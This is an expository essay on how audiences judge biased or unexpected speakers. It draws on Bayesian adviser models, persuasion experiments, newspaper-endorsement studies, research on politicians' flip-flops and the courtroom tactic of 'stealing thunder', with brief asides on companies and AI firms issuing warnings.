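A neutral consultant is right 75% of the time, whatever the truth is. His warning has a ratio of 3 and raises her estimate to 43%. That is too low for her to drain the reservoir, so she would leave it full whatever he said, and his advice is useless to her. The campaigner's warning raises her estimate to only 24%, so his advice is useless too. But the manager's warning raises it to 75%, and she drains the reservoir. If she follows his advice, she makes the right decision 88% of the time.

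The manager's warning about the dam can change the listener's mind because he favours the dam. Myers (1998) applies this idea to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*, arguing that a biased adviser who makes an unexpected recommendation alerts a leader to harmful consequences in a way that a neutral adviser cannot. Similarly, a reader might take guidance from a newspaper's endorsement of a candidate from the party it usually opposes.

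Bias isn't valuable in itself, however. A neutral consultant who was right 90% of the time would serve the mayor better than the manager, since his warning would raise her estimate of the risk to 69% and she would decide correctly 90% of the time. The manager also stays silent about 40% of unsafe dams. If the mayor feared a flood so much that she would drain the reservoir at any risk above 9%, she would already intend to drain it, and advice could change her decision only by reassuring her. The campaigner would then be more useful than the manager, because only the campaigner's silence would bring her estimate below 9%.

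*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) builds on Calvert's work with a model in which the adviser chooses strategically what to say. A policy-maker is considering a project worth *p* + *e* to her, where *p* is her own leaning towards it and *e* is an unknown amount, equally likely to be anywhere between −*t* and *t*. The adviser knows *e* and has a leaning of his own. He recommends the project if his leaning plus *e* is positive, and otherwise advises against it.

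Suppose *t* is 10 and her leaning is 2. An adviser with a leaning of −7 opposes the project unless *e* is at least 7. When he says no, she learns that *e* lies between −10 and 7, which averages −1.5. Adding her leaning of 2 gives 0.5, which is still positive. His objection therefore doesn't change her decision to go ahead, because he would have objected to almost anything.

Her best adviser shares her leaning and gives her an average gain of 3.6, compared with 2 if she has no adviser. But an adviser with no leaning gives her 3.5, so in this example almost all of the benefit comes from avoiding a hostile adviser rather than from finding one who shares her leaning.

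Like-minded advisers mostly tell people what they already think and only occasionally surprise them. Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, concludes that their advice is therefore likely to reinforce existing beliefs over time and can polarise opinion. People may also have reason to choose an adviser who disagrees with them. Che and Kartik (2007), in *Opinions as Incentives*, find that such an adviser has more incentive to gather information, though he reveals less of what he finds.

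Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018), in *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, tested how well people make this choice. Participants earned money for correctly guessing whether a hidden state was green or orange. They knew the chance of each, and before guessing they picked one of two computerised sources with opposite biases. In rounds where a source could give a false report, the best choice was the source biased towards the more likely colour, for the same reason that the mayor should ask the manager.

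In other rounds the sources never said anything false but sometimes said nothing. The best choice then was the source biased against the likelier colour. Someone who leans towards green will guess green if she hears nothing, so she needs the source most likely to reveal orange when orange is true.

Participants found it hard to choose the better source. Those who did improved their guesses about seven times as much as those who picked the worse one. Participants who always chose the source that leaned their way were as common as those who chose correctly. So a person who seeks out like-minded advisers may be following Calvert's reasoning, but may equally be using a rule of thumb that happens to work in some settings.

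### Where real listeners depart from the rule

A listener can use the rule to work out what she should conclude from her own estimates of *a* and *b*, but she needs some other basis for those estimates and for her belief before the warning. Even when experimenters supply all the numbers, people depart from the rule in consistent ways.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about which of two equally likely states was true. People overreacted to weak signals, treating very weak ones as about twice as strong as they were, and underreacted to strong ones. They switched from overreacting to underreacting at signals that were right 64% of the time (a likelihood ratio of about 1.8).

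The results fit a formula in which perceived strength is 0.88 times the true strength to the power 0.76, where strength is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If the woman below the dam followed this formula, she would treat the manager's ratio of 12 as about 5.8 and raise her estimate from 20% to only 59%, instead of the 75% given by the rule. The campaigner's warning would raise it from 20% to 25%, one point too high. The gap between the reluctant manager and the habitual campaigner would shrink from 51 points to 34. This might partly explain why Wood's readers changed their opinions so little when Jim H. took an unexpected side, though they also had to work out for themselves how strong the evidence from his position was.

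Augenblick and colleagues also found this pattern outside the laboratory, in over 5 million sports bets and in the prices of stock-index options. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and each piece of news was weak evidence about it, and too little when the outcome was near and the news was strong evidence.

The effect of repetition is harder to predict. Augenblick and colleagues found that people underreact to the number of signals they receive, so several independent warnings may persuade them less than they should. But Charness and colleagues also point to experiments on *correlation neglect*, in which people treat signals that share a source as though they were independent. A listener who makes that mistake will be moved by repetition that should not change her belief. If the campaigner says the same thing ten times, she multiplies her odds by about 1.3 each time and ends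 at about 76%, slightly higher than after a single warning from the manager.

People also tend to learn too little from silence. Charness and colleagues cite experiments in which participants were not suspicious enough of others who failed to disclose information. If that holds for warnings, an audience used to the campaigner's warnings may barely notice when he stops, even though his silence should change their views more than another warning would.

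## When surprise brings scrutiny and no added trust

Bayes' rule specifies how much a listener should change her belief after weighing what she heard. Real listeners also decide how much effort to put into weighing it, and their view of the speaker affects that decision. The homeowner whose roofer told her to keep her old roof may not bother to go into the loft and check the rafters, though she might well have done so if he had told her to buy a new one.

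*Scrutiny* is how carefully an audience weighs a speaker's arguments. To measure it, researchers write two versions of a message supporting the same proposal, one with strong arguments and one with weak ones. They first test both versions on people told to think hard, to check that the strong arguments prompt mostly favourable thoughts and the weak ones mostly unfavourable thoughts. Each participant in the main experiment then reads one version and rates the proposal. Careful readers should rate it much higher after strong arguments than after weak ones, while careless readers should rate it about the same, so researchers use the gap between the two average ratings to measure scrutiny. A well-liked speaker may raise both averages equally, which makes him more persuasive but leaves the gap unchanged.

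### Why an honest speaker gets an easier hearing

In *Source Attributions and Persuasion*, Priester and Petty (1995) proposed that people who would rather not think hard skip the effort when they can assume a speaker is truthful. In a preliminary study, they found that people associated an accurate message with honesty more than with any other trait of a speaker. They then ran three experiments in which they made a speaker seem honest by either describing his past honesty or having him take an unexpected position.

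According to Petty and colleagues' summary of the experiment with unexpected positions, readers found the speaker who broke the expectation more trustworthy and scrutinised his arguments less. This pattern was clearest among people low in *need for cognition*, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. People who scored high scrutinised the message whoever it came from. There is a hint of the same pattern in Wood's experiment, where readers who thought Jim H. was unbiased remembered fewer of his arguments.

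Yet other kinds of broken expectation usually make people more careful. Maheswaran and Chaiken (1991), in *Promoting Systematic Processing in Low-Motivation Settings*, gave people a message whose quality either matched or contradicted what they had been led to expect. Participants with more at stake read it carefully either way, while those with little at stake did so only when it contradicted their expectation.

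Petty and colleagues cite two similar results. Baker and Petty (1994) found that people expect most others to agree with them, and that they scrutinise a message more when they learn that the majority doesn't. Smith and Petty (1995) found that readers scrutinised a message more when it stressed the positive side of an issue and they had expected the negative side, or the reverse. None of these surprises involved a speaker giving anything up.

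Petty and colleagues base their explanation on that omission. They argue that in the earlier experiments on speakers' positions, the speaker's sacrifice made him look honest, so readers had little reason to examine his arguments. A position that surprised readers without making the speaker look honest would puzzle them, and they should then read more carefully to resolve the puzzle.

To test this, the researchers needed a speaker who would surprise people without earning their trust. They chose someone who argues against his own group's interest. This should surprise people, because they expect others to be loyal to their groups. But they may trust him more if he seems fair-minded, or less if he seems disloyal. A speaker who defends his group may likewise seem either biased or dependable.

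### The scholarship essays

In their first experiment, 66 students at Ohio State University read the opening paragraph of an essay by "Bill Johnston", who was writing to the University of Iowa about who should get free tuition. All the readers were White and none had parents who had attended Ohio State, so that they would have no stake in the groups involved. The paragraph gave Bill's position and promised reasons for it, but stopped before giving them, so readers could judge him only by the side he took.

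Half the students read that a single student would win the scholarship and that Bill was a finalist. He argued that it should go either to himself or to another finalist, David Matthews. The other half read that the scholarships would go to one group of students. Bill, who was Black and whose parents had not attended his university, argued that they should go either to minority students or to the children of alumni. The students then rated his trustworthiness and their own surprise on scales from −3 to +3.

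| Bill argued for | Expected? | Trustworthiness | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Himself | Yes | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Another finalist | No | 1.86 | 2.13 |
| Minority students | Yes | 1.36 | −1.26 |
| Children of alumni | No | 0.87 | 1.56 |

Bill gained about a point of trust by arguing for his rival instead of himself. When he argued for the alumni's children instead of his own group, he lost about half a point, though a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.22). Going against his group raised the surprise rating by 2.8 points, compared with 1.6 for going against his own interest, so a lack of surprise can't explain why it gained him no trust.

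When the students explained why Bill wrote what he did, they used an average of 1.14 words for personality traits if only he or a rival could win, and 30% of them called him selfish or selfless. Those who called him selfless also tended to trust him more. When groups were competing, the students used only 0.32 trait words, and nobody mentioned selfishness or selflessness. They had noticed something odd but didn't seem to know what to conclude about him.

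The experiment found no significant difference, but with only about 16 students in each version, it may have been too small to detect one. Still, a gain as large as the one Bill got from backing his rival is unlikely, because the published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 1.3 points to a gain of about 0.3.

A more serious problem is that the loyal Bill always favoured minority students and the disloyal Bill always favoured the children of alumni. Readers might have found scholarships for alumni's children odd or unappealing, whoever proposed them. The researchers therefore ran a further study with 48 people, in which the writer was either a Black student whose parents were not alumni or a White student whose parents were. Either writer could favour minority students or alumni's children. Readers were again much more surprised by a writer who went against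 his group (0.67 versus −2.04), and trusted him about as much as one who didn't (1.42 versus 1.38).

Self-interest and group interest overlap more than those labels suggest. A minority student who argues that free tuition should go to other people's children is presumably giving up free tuition himself, just as he does when he argues for a rival finalist. The students who read about groups apparently didn't see this as a sacrifice, since none of them called him selfless. A speaker may get no credit for a personal sacrifice because the audience is thinking about his group.

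### What readers did with the arguments

The second experiment measured scrutiny. Petty and colleagues gave 288 students, again White and not the children of alumni, a newspaper article by a student at another university. The article proposed letting either minority students or the children of alumni at the University of Iowa earn free tuition through two years of service to the university. The writer was again either Black with no alumni parents or White with alumni parents, and readers learned which group he favoured before they saw his arguments. The proposal didn't affect them, so the researchers expected them to read it fairly casually unless something caught their attention.

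In the strong version, the writer argued that students' work would save the university money it could spend on research, teaching and hiring outstanding professors. In the weak version, the writer argued that the savings could pay for paint, mowing equipment and shrubbery. Readers then rated the service programme on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Readers | Writer's position | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap |
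|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Expected | 5.04 | 4.83 | 0.21 |
| All | Unexpected | 5.94 | 4.65 | 1.29 |
| Low need for cognition | Expected | 5.00 | 5.35 | −0.35 |
| Low need for cognition | Unexpected | 6.07 | 4.45 | 1.62 |
| High need for cognition | Expected | 5.08 | 4.32 | 0.76 |
| High need for cognition | Unexpected | 5.80 | 4.84 | 0.96 |

Strong arguments beat weak ones by 1.29 points when the writer favoured the other group, but the quality of his arguments made no reliable difference when he favoured his own. Nearly all of this change came from people who don't much enjoy thinking. They paid close attention to argument quality only when the writer favoured the other group, and ignored it otherwise. People who do enjoy thinking told strong arguments from weak ones about equally well in both cases.

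Across the two sets of experiments, people low in need for cognition scrutinize a message less when an unexpected position makes the speaker look honest, as Priester and Petty found, but more when the position only surprises them. Petty and colleagues infer that surprise raises scrutiny, that trust lowers it, and that trust has the stronger effect when a speaker produces both.

Unexpectedly, the Black writer was more persuasive overall when he favoured the children of alumni (5.62) than when he favoured minority students (4.75), but the White writer gained nothing by going against his group. The researchers suggest that White readers paid more attention to the position a Black writer took. They can't separate the effect of his race from that of his parents' education, because the two always varied together. The increase in scrutiny didn't depend on the writer, but going against a group may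 sometimes also make a writer more persuasive directly.

### How far to trust these results

No single experiment tested the whole explanation, which depends on combining results from different experiments. The researchers measured trust and surprise but not scrutiny in the first experiment, and scrutiny but not trust or surprise in the second. They also never compared the effects of self-interest and group interest on scrutiny in the same experiment, and relied on earlier work for self-interest. Petty and colleagues acknowledge both gaps. A critic could add that all the readers were students at one American university, and that every message was about who should get help with tuition.

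The role of need for cognition is also less certain than the table suggests. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an atlas of replications, describes how the Many Labs 3 project repeated a classic 1983 experiment with 2,365 participants. Strong arguments persuaded people more than weak ones, but this advantage was not reliably larger among those who enjoy thinking. In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) tried again with an improved procedure and 1,219 people at nine sites. They did find a larger advantage among people who enjoy thinking, though the effect was much smaller than in the study whose procedure they copied.

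Neither replication involved a speaker who broke an expectation, so neither directly tested whether surprise raises scrutiny. They support the basic measure, since strong arguments were reliably more persuasive than weak ones. But they suggest that differences between kinds of reader may be small, and hard to detect with the 31 to 42 people in each of Petty and colleagues' eight groups. The overall finding, that arguments mattered more when the writer was surprising, is safer than the finding about which readers produced that effect.

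There is also some doubt about what a "strong" argument is. Areni and Lutz (1988) argue in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* that researchers in this tradition had confused an argument's strength with its valence. Roughly, strength is how likely a claimed consequence is to follow, and valence is how good or bad that consequence would be. The tuition arguments seem open to this criticism. Hiring outstanding professors is more attractive than buying shrubs, but the writer offers no better proof that it would happen. Readers who preferred the strong version were certainly paying attention to what it said, but they may not have been asking whether it was true.

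### Which case a company resembles

Neither experiment by Petty and colleagues involved a company, so we can only infer how their results apply to one. Bill Johnston was a single student, while a company has owners, staff and competitors. Which result applies probably depends on what the company speaks against and who the audience thinks is speaking.

A company criticising its own product looks most like Bill giving up his scholarship. Suppose a manufacturer announces that its best-selling heater can catch fire. If customers think the announcement will reduce its sales, the obvious explanation is that the heater is dangerous, and they should trust the announcement without much checking. But they may also suspect that the company expects a regulator to force a recall anyway, or that it wants people to buy the new model.

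Sellers can even profit from speaking against their own products. *(De)marketing to Manage Consumer Quality Inferences* (2014) finds that a seller can benefit from "demarketing" its product when customers know that sales depend partly on marketing and partly on quality. This makes sense because buyers have more reason to credit a product's quality if it sells well without marketing. An AI company that calls its model dangerous is in a similar position, because a dangerous model is presumably also a powerful one, and some customers want power. An audience that thinks of this will discount the warning.

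The closest experiments with firms are on advertising. *Decoding Demarketing Advertising* compared ordinary green advertisements with ones that discouraged consumption, and found that consumers rated the ordinary ones higher. These ratings don't measure trust, and people may simply dislike being told to buy less. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a company automatically gains by arguing against its own sales.

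Motives also matter when companies do good works. Yoon, Gürhan-Canli and Schwarz (2006), in *The Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Activities on Companies With Bad Reputations*, found in three experiments that such works improved a company's image when consumers thought its motives were sincere, had no effect when the motives were ambiguous, and damaged its image when the motives seemed insincere. The ambiguous case looks much like Bill's when he went against his group. In the insincere case, an apparent sacrifice can harm the company because people may take it for a trick.

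When a company speaks against its industry, for instance by asking for stricter laws on everyone in it, the case seems more like Bill's argument against minority students. The statement may be surprising, but the company's motive is unclear. It may be putting the public first, or it may have noticed that the laws would hurt smaller competitors more. The company's interests can conflict with the industry's, which was not true of Bill and his group. I therefore expect such statements to bring scrutiny more often than trust.

 

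Much may depend on the audience, however. The students were not on either side of the contest between the two groups, but people who already distrust an industry may welcome a company that breaks with the rest of it. *Source-Inconsistent News From Partisan Media* (2025) similarly predicts that partisans will think better of the other side's news outlets when those outlets carry stories at odds with the outlets' own ideology.

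Audience reactions to employees are harder to predict. If a company publishes a warning by one of its own safety researchers, she runs no risk, and people will probably treat it as the company's statement. If she speaks without permission, she may lose her job, which looks like a personal sacrifice, but she is also being disloyal to her employer. The group version of the scholarship essay combined sacrifice and disloyalty, since Bill gave up his own chance of free tuition along with his group's, and readers gave him no extra trust. An employee might therefore do better if her audience knows what she personally stands to lose. If the news coverage focuses on a split within the company, people may see only the disloyalty.

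### When the arguments decide

A speaker who gets scrutiny without added trust depends on the strength of his arguments. In the second experiment, a writer with strong arguments gained 0.90 points by going against his group, and one with weak arguments lost 0.18. Judging by the published standard deviations, the gain is about three times its standard error and the loss about half of its own, so only the gain is well established. Among readers low in need for cognition, though, the writer with weak arguments lost 0.90.

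An unexpected warning may therefore get a company a careful reading but no added trust. Suppose an AI company surprises people by saying that its new model could help someone attack a power grid. If it describes the test, reports how often the model succeeded and lets outsiders repeat the work, careful readers have evidence that could persuade them. If it says only that its staff are deeply worried, those readers will find little to persuade them, and the company might have done as well with inattentive ones.

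Careful reading is a limited safeguard. Most people can't judge a test of an AI model, however hard they try. And if Areni and Lutz's criticism is right, attentive readers may respond to how terrible the predicted attack would be and give little weight to how well the company has shown that it could happen.

An audience that does believe the company is making a sacrifice is easier to persuade and to mislead. If Priester and Petty's results carry over to companies, the people least inclined to think hard would check such a warning least, and a badly supported warning could persuade them as easily as a well-supported one.

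## How a speaker's record changes what audiences expect

People who know only a speaker's job and the groups he belongs to have to predict his position from those. Once they have heard him a few times, they can also use his past statements. If the two predictions conflict, his past statements usually deserve more weight, because they are evidence about him in particular rather than about everyone with his job.

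Suppose a retired general is about to speak on the defence budget. A listener thinks that one general in ten is a critic of military spending, and that a critic would call for cuts 90% of the time and any other general 5% of the time. (These figures are invented.) She should put the chance that he will call for cuts at 13.5% (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05). If he does, Bayes' rule raises the chance that he is a critic from 10% to 67%, and the chance that he will call for cuts in his next speech rises to 62%. If he calls for cuts in that speech too, the chance that he will do so in a third is 88%.

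Two speeches have reversed her expectation, and she would now be surprised only if he defended the budget. Real listeners probably change their expectations more slowly, since they miss speeches, forget them, or attribute the first one to the occasion.

### Newspapers that back the other party

Many American newspapers endorse a presidential candidate shortly before the election, and regular readers can often guess which one. The economists Brian Knight and Chun-Fang Chiang used these endorsements to estimate how much more an unexpected endorsement influences voters than an expected one does. They released the study as a working paper, *Media Bias and Influence* (Knight and Chiang 2008), and later as an article with the same title (Chiang and Knight 2011). The figures below come from the working paper.

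In the months before the 2000 and 2004 elections, the National Annenberg Election Surveys asked hundreds of people a day how they would vote and which newspaper they read most often. Knight and Chiang added the date of each paper's endorsement and the candidate it backed. They had 32,014 respondents, who read 166 papers in 2000 and 212 in 2004. About 12% answered after their paper had made its endorsement, so the researchers could compare them with similar readers of the same paper who had answered earlier. Comparing readers of different papers would have been misleading, because people tend to choose a paper they already agree with.

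To estimate each newspaper's chance of endorsing the Democrat, Knight and Chiang used the share of its readers who supported him before the endorsement, the newspaper group that owned it, if any, and the election year. In 2000, the *New York Times* had an estimated 90% chance of endorsing the Democrat, Al Gore. The *Dallas Morning News* had a 17% chance, and the *Washington Post*, at 54%, was close to neutral.

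In Knight and Chiang's model, each newspaper gets imperfect information about which candidate is better, and endorses the Democrat if that information favours him strongly enough. A left-leaning paper sets a lower threshold for endorsing the Democrat than a right-leaning one does. Readers know roughly where the threshold is, but they see only the endorsement, not the information behind it. They can infer only that the information passed the threshold, so the endorsement should impress them more if the threshold was high. Knight and Chiang measure an endorsement's credibility by how favourable the information would be, on average, given that it passed the threshold. This average is φ(*p*)/*P*, where *P* is the chance that the paper would endorse the candidate, *p* is the threshold in standard deviations, and φ(*p*) is the height of the normal curve at *p*.

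They estimated that each unit of credibility moves 2.9% of a paper's readers towards the endorsed candidate. They also tried a simpler measure, in which an endorsement's influence is proportional to the chance that the paper would have backed the other candidate. The two measures give similar results:

| Chance that the paper would back this candidate | Readers moved, by credibility | Readers moved, by simpler measure |
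|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 5.1% | 4.2% |

Most real surprises were milder than the one in the last row. The *Denver Post* had a 35% chance of endorsing Gore in 2000 and did. The researchers estimate that its endorsement moved about 3% of its readers, while the *New York Times*'s endorsement of Gore moved about half a percent. But judging by the published standard error, the *Denver Post* could have moved anywhere from less than half a percent to nearly 6% of its readers.

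The model also assumes that influence rises with credibility, which builds in the gap between the newspapers. A test without that assumption provides better evidence. When the researchers treated all endorsements as equally persuasive, the average effect was small and indistinguishable from zero. When they included both whether a newspaper had made an endorsement and how credible that endorsement was, only credibility predicted how people would vote. Readers seem to have largely ignored endorsements they could have predicted.

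A left-leaning paper might also have few readers left to win over to the Democrat, which would make its expected endorsement look weak even if nobody discounted it. To check this, Knight and Chiang looked only at the 12,601 respondents who called themselves moderates, and the estimated effect of credibility rose from 2.9 to 5.1 points. Chiang and Knight also report in the published article that endorsements influenced moderates more. However, the effect of credibility was clear in 2004 but not in 2000, the year of the *Denver Post* example. The estimate also became unreliable when the researchers based a paper's leaning on the politics of everyone in its area instead of its own readers.

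### A paper's own past

Expectations based on a newspaper's ownership or its readers' politics come from its situation and group. Knight and Chiang also used a newspaper's record to estimate what readers expected, counting how often it had endorsed Democrats for president since 1960. The effect was about the same size as before, 2.7 points, though only marginally significant. Among newspapers with more than five past endorsements, it was 5.1 points and more reliable. The larger effect may mean that readers have firmer expectations of a newspaper with a long record, but a longer record also gives researchers a better estimate of its leaning.

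The researchers didn't compare the two kinds of expectation, so their results don't show which one readers follow when a newspaper's owner leads them to expect one endorsement and its history leads them to expect another. No one asked readers what they expected, either.

They also had to leave out every newspaper that had always backed the same party. The formula gives such a paper no chance of switching, so its usual endorsement has no credibility and a switch would be infinitely credible. These papers are the closest examples in the data of a speaker who always says the same thing. Without them, this part of the study can't show how readers would react if one changed sides.

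For the remaining newspapers, a strong political leaning makes an endorsement of their own party's candidate less persuasive and an endorsement of the opponent more persuasive. By the researchers' formula, the *New York Times* had a 90% chance of endorsing Al Gore, which would move about 0.5% of its readers towards him, and a 10% chance of endorsing George W. Bush, which would move about 5% towards Bush. Weighted by their chances, these effects cancel out, so a biased newspaper can't help its party on average if readers allow for its leaning in this way.

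### Biased speakers and dishonest ones

Whether changing sides helps a speaker depends partly on why the audience distrusted him in the first place. In *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion*, Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020) distinguish bias (a skewed view of the facts) from untrustworthiness (dishonesty), a distinction similar to that between knowledge bias and reporting bias. They showed in two experiments that people treat the two as different faults. In three more studies, they found that bias makes a speaker less credible and less persuasive even after accounting for how dishonest, ignorant or unpleasant he seems.

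Courthouse News describes an experiment in which 169 undergraduates read an invented story about aid workers. One worker, Roger, recommended sending aid to a place called Rutu. According to Science 2.0's *Fake news or just bias different from our own*, students who learned that Roger had worked in Rutu thought his recommendation was biased and found it less credible. They still considered him honest, expert and likeable.

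The researchers then looked at speakers who change their position. Mimikama's *Almost as unbelievable as fake news*, an article on an Austrian fact-checking site, reported before the study was published that changing position made a biased source more credible but had no effect on the credibility of a dishonest one. Wallace's explanation is that a biased but honest source would change its mind only for a strong reason.

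This makes sense if audiences expect biased people to be consistent. Someone with a skewed view of the facts will see each new fact in the same skewed way, so he should keep reaching the same conclusion. Wallace's example of bias is a grandmother who says her grandson Johnny is the best soccer player around. Her neighbours don't believe her, though they have no doubt that she means it. If she told them Johnny wasn't good enough for the school team, they would be surprised but would probably believe her, because her affection for him can't explain the remark and they trust her to say what she thinks.

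A dishonest person says whatever suits him, and what suits him can change from week to week. Suppose a sports agent praises a young player in March and criticizes him in April. A club that knows the agent is a liar has no reason to expect consistency, so the change shouldn't surprise it much. The club can also readily explain the change by supposing that the agent now earns more by promoting someone else. It doesn't need to know what he gains, because it already believes he says whatever suits him.

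In both cases the speaker's new position contrasts with an earlier one, but the earlier one is strong evidence of what the speaker believed only if it was sincere. The grandmother's neighbours can compare two sincere opinions, while the club has reason to doubt both statements it heard. Even if the grandmother gains credibility, she may not change many minds, as the experiment with Jim H. showed.

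### When a change of mind looks like a broken promise

Research on politicians is less encouraging for people who change positions. The Stanford Review's *A guide to flip flopping* describes work by the political scientist Robert Van Houweling on candidates who favour higher taxes on the rich. When a candidate had always held that position, 84% of voters believed he would try to raise those taxes. When he had previously wanted to cut them, only 54% believed he would try to raise them, while 36% expected him to leave them alone and 8% expected him to pursue cuts.

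The grandmother's change of mind was evidence about whether Johnny can play, which her neighbours wanted to know, but these voters wanted to know what the candidate would do in office, and his change of mind was evidence that he might change it again. He may have convinced some of them that higher taxes are a good idea while leaving them unsure that he would introduce any. The Psychonomic Society's *All previous statements are inoperative* makes the related point that people value consistency because they take it as a sign of commitment, and describes the evidence on whether switching hurts politicians as mixed.

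Audiences judge a speaker more harshly for changing position if he presented his old position as a matter of morality. The University of Utah reports that audiences in one group of studies expected leaders to stick to their moral views and considered this an obligation. They saw a leader who abandoned a moral position as a hypocrite, even when they agreed with the new one. They were less harsh if the leader connected the change with a personally transformative experience. Such an experience gives the audience a reason for the change other than convenience, as the article on pornography may have done for Jim H.

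According to LSE's *While the public punishes politicians who flip flop* (2022), people judge a politician's recent switch more harshly than a move away from a position held many years ago, and less harshly if the politician gives persuasive reasons. A speaker who changes position once, after several years and with a good explanation, therefore need not get a reputation for shifting, though several quick changes, each in a convenient direction, will probably create one.

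A speaker's reversals can also have no effect for reasons unrelated to expectation. Maryland Today's *Freedom flip flop* reports that Americans don't change their opinion of Donald Trump when he reverses himself on major policies. The researchers attribute this to how entrenched opinions of him are, though an audience that had stopped being surprised by his reversals might react the same way.

### When the audience learns that candour is a tactic

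Lawyers sometimes reveal a damaging fact about their own side before the other side can, which they call *stealing thunder*. This resembles speaking against one's interest, because jurors expect a lawyer to present only what helps the client.

*Playing with Fire* (Stanchi, 2008) reviews the experiments for an audience of lawyers. In one mock trial, the family of a shipyard worker argued that asbestos had caused his lung cancer. Their expert witness relied on medical records, although he had testified in an earlier case that this method was unscientific. The family won over 43% of jurors when the defence brought up the earlier testimony, 65% when the expert brought it up himself, and 58% when nobody mentioned it. In both versions where the testimony came up, the expert gave the same weak excuse, that an expert can testify for either side of a controversial question, so a better answer can't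 explain the difference between them.

Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, investigated how the tactic works and whether an opponent can defeat it. As Stanchi describes their experiments, mock jurors read the transcript of a trial over a head-on collision that killed a driver. The surviving driver, charged with vehicular homicide, blamed the death on slow emergency services. He had been drinking at a party before the crash. In some versions of the transcript, the prosecutor got him to admit this under cross-examination, and in others he volunteered it while his own lawyer was questioning him. Jurors returned fewer guilty verdicts when he volunteered it without any excuse.

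In the second experiment, the researchers added a version in which the prosecutor accused the defendant of trying to manipulate the jury by revealing damaging information first. The advantage disappeared, and the verdicts no longer differed significantly from those in the version where the prosecutor had revealed the drinking. When the prosecutor merely repeated what the defendant had already volunteered, jurors were about as lenient as when he didn't raise it again.

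The accusation gave jurors a selfish explanation for a statement that had seemed candid. They may have been just as surprised as before that a defendant would volunteer it, but they apparently no longer counted it in his favour.

Jurors did not punish a defendant whose tactic had been exposed significantly more than one whose damaging fact had been revealed by the other side. Stanchi discusses *reactance*, the hostility people feel when they think someone is manipulating them, which could have produced a heavier penalty. She finds a hint of such a penalty in another experiment. Howard and colleagues made a recorded trial either easy or difficult to follow, and stealing thunder reduced guilty verdicts only among jurors who struggled to follow it. Jurors who could listen carefully were more likely to convict a defendant who had volunteered the damaging fact. They may have recognised the tactic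 without anyone pointing it out.

### How far the courtroom applies

Stealing thunder may not work mainly by making the speaker credible. In the first of Dolnik and colleagues' experiments, the defendant's bare admission that he had been drinking reduced guilty verdicts without making him more credible. Jurors who heard him add that he had thought he was fit to drive found him more credible, but they didn't return significantly fewer guilty verdicts. The researchers found that jurors reinterpreted the evidence and thought the drinking less damaging when he mentioned it himself. They may have reasoned that a guilty man would have kept quiet about it.

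Kotowski (2004), in *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information*, criticises how the researchers ruled out credibility as a cause. Their measure combined expertise and trustworthiness, which might have different effects, and they gave no evidence that it was reliable. Their test could also miss credibility if it was one of several causes. The effect of exposure on verdicts is clearer than the reason for it.

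Kotowski also tested a milder form of exposure. If an audience knows somebody else could reveal a damaging fact, the speaker gives up less by revealing it first, and the audience should give him less credit. Kotowski had 180 students read stories about a court case, a job application and a date. In some versions, the students knew the fact could come out anyway. Knowing this made no significant difference to how credible or persuasive they found the speaker.

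But volunteering the fact had brought the speaker almost no benefit in any version, so this knowledge could hardly reduce it. In the job story, an applicant for a bank post who admitted that an earlier employer had fired him for stealing did worse than an applicant the students heard nothing bad about. Kotowski suspects that the students weren't trying very hard. The questionnaire was 25 pages long, and he had to replace 33 of the 180 copies because students had left so much of them blank. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that audiences ignore what a speaker would have had to reveal anyway.

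### Which losses a speaker can reverse

A speaker can lose the persuasive effect of an unexpected position by having a predictable record, a reputation for shifting, or a tactic that audiences have seen through. The predictable speaker can regain it most easily, by taking the other side. The *Denver Post* endorsed Bush in 2004 after backing Gore in 2000, while the *Chicago Sun-Times* switched from the Republican to the Democrat. But switching sides doesn't make a speaker's usual message surprising again. The general who keeps calling for cuts can hope to surprise only people who haven't heard him before. With everyone else he has to rely on his arguments, because his warnings, like those of the campaigner against the dam, have a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning he would be about as likely to give them if they were false.

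The sports agent also can't switch sides often, because each switch makes clubs expect the next one more, until neither position surprises them much. In the model, a newspaper that backs each party half the time still moves about 2.3% of its readers with either endorsement, because its choices are assumed to depend on which candidate is better. The sports agent may praise and criticise players equally often, but clubs think his choices depend on his commission, so they learn little about a player from his praise or criticism.

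A speaker with the agent's reputation therefore has to show that he will keep a position after it stops benefiting him. Staying consistent while he still benefits doesn't show this, and he may wait years for a chance to do so. The finding that people forgive old switches more readily than recent ones suggests that such a reputation can fade, but it doesn't show that the speaker would then gain from taking an unexpected position.

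An exposed tactic is probably the hardest to recover from, because the audience can explain the next admission the same way. Denying the accusation won't help much, since a manipulator would deny it too. The accuser's standing might matter. LSE reports that when voters, activists or the media criticised a politician for flip-flopping, the criticism backfired and people thought better of him. Dolnik and colleagues tested only a prosecutor's accusation, within a single trial.

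The accusation of manipulation should also fail if the admission is too damaging to be a tactic. A defendant who expects the prosecutor to raise a matter has reason to disclose it first, but that reason disappears if nobody else could have found it out. In an earlier assault trial that Stanchi describes, jurors were more likely to believe a defendant was guilty if he volunteered his past convictions than if they never heard of them. Revealing a fact that would otherwise have stayed hidden is therefore a sacrifice. However, jurors would have to know that it would have stayed hidden, and a defendant who has just been accused of manipulating them would have trouble convincing them of that.

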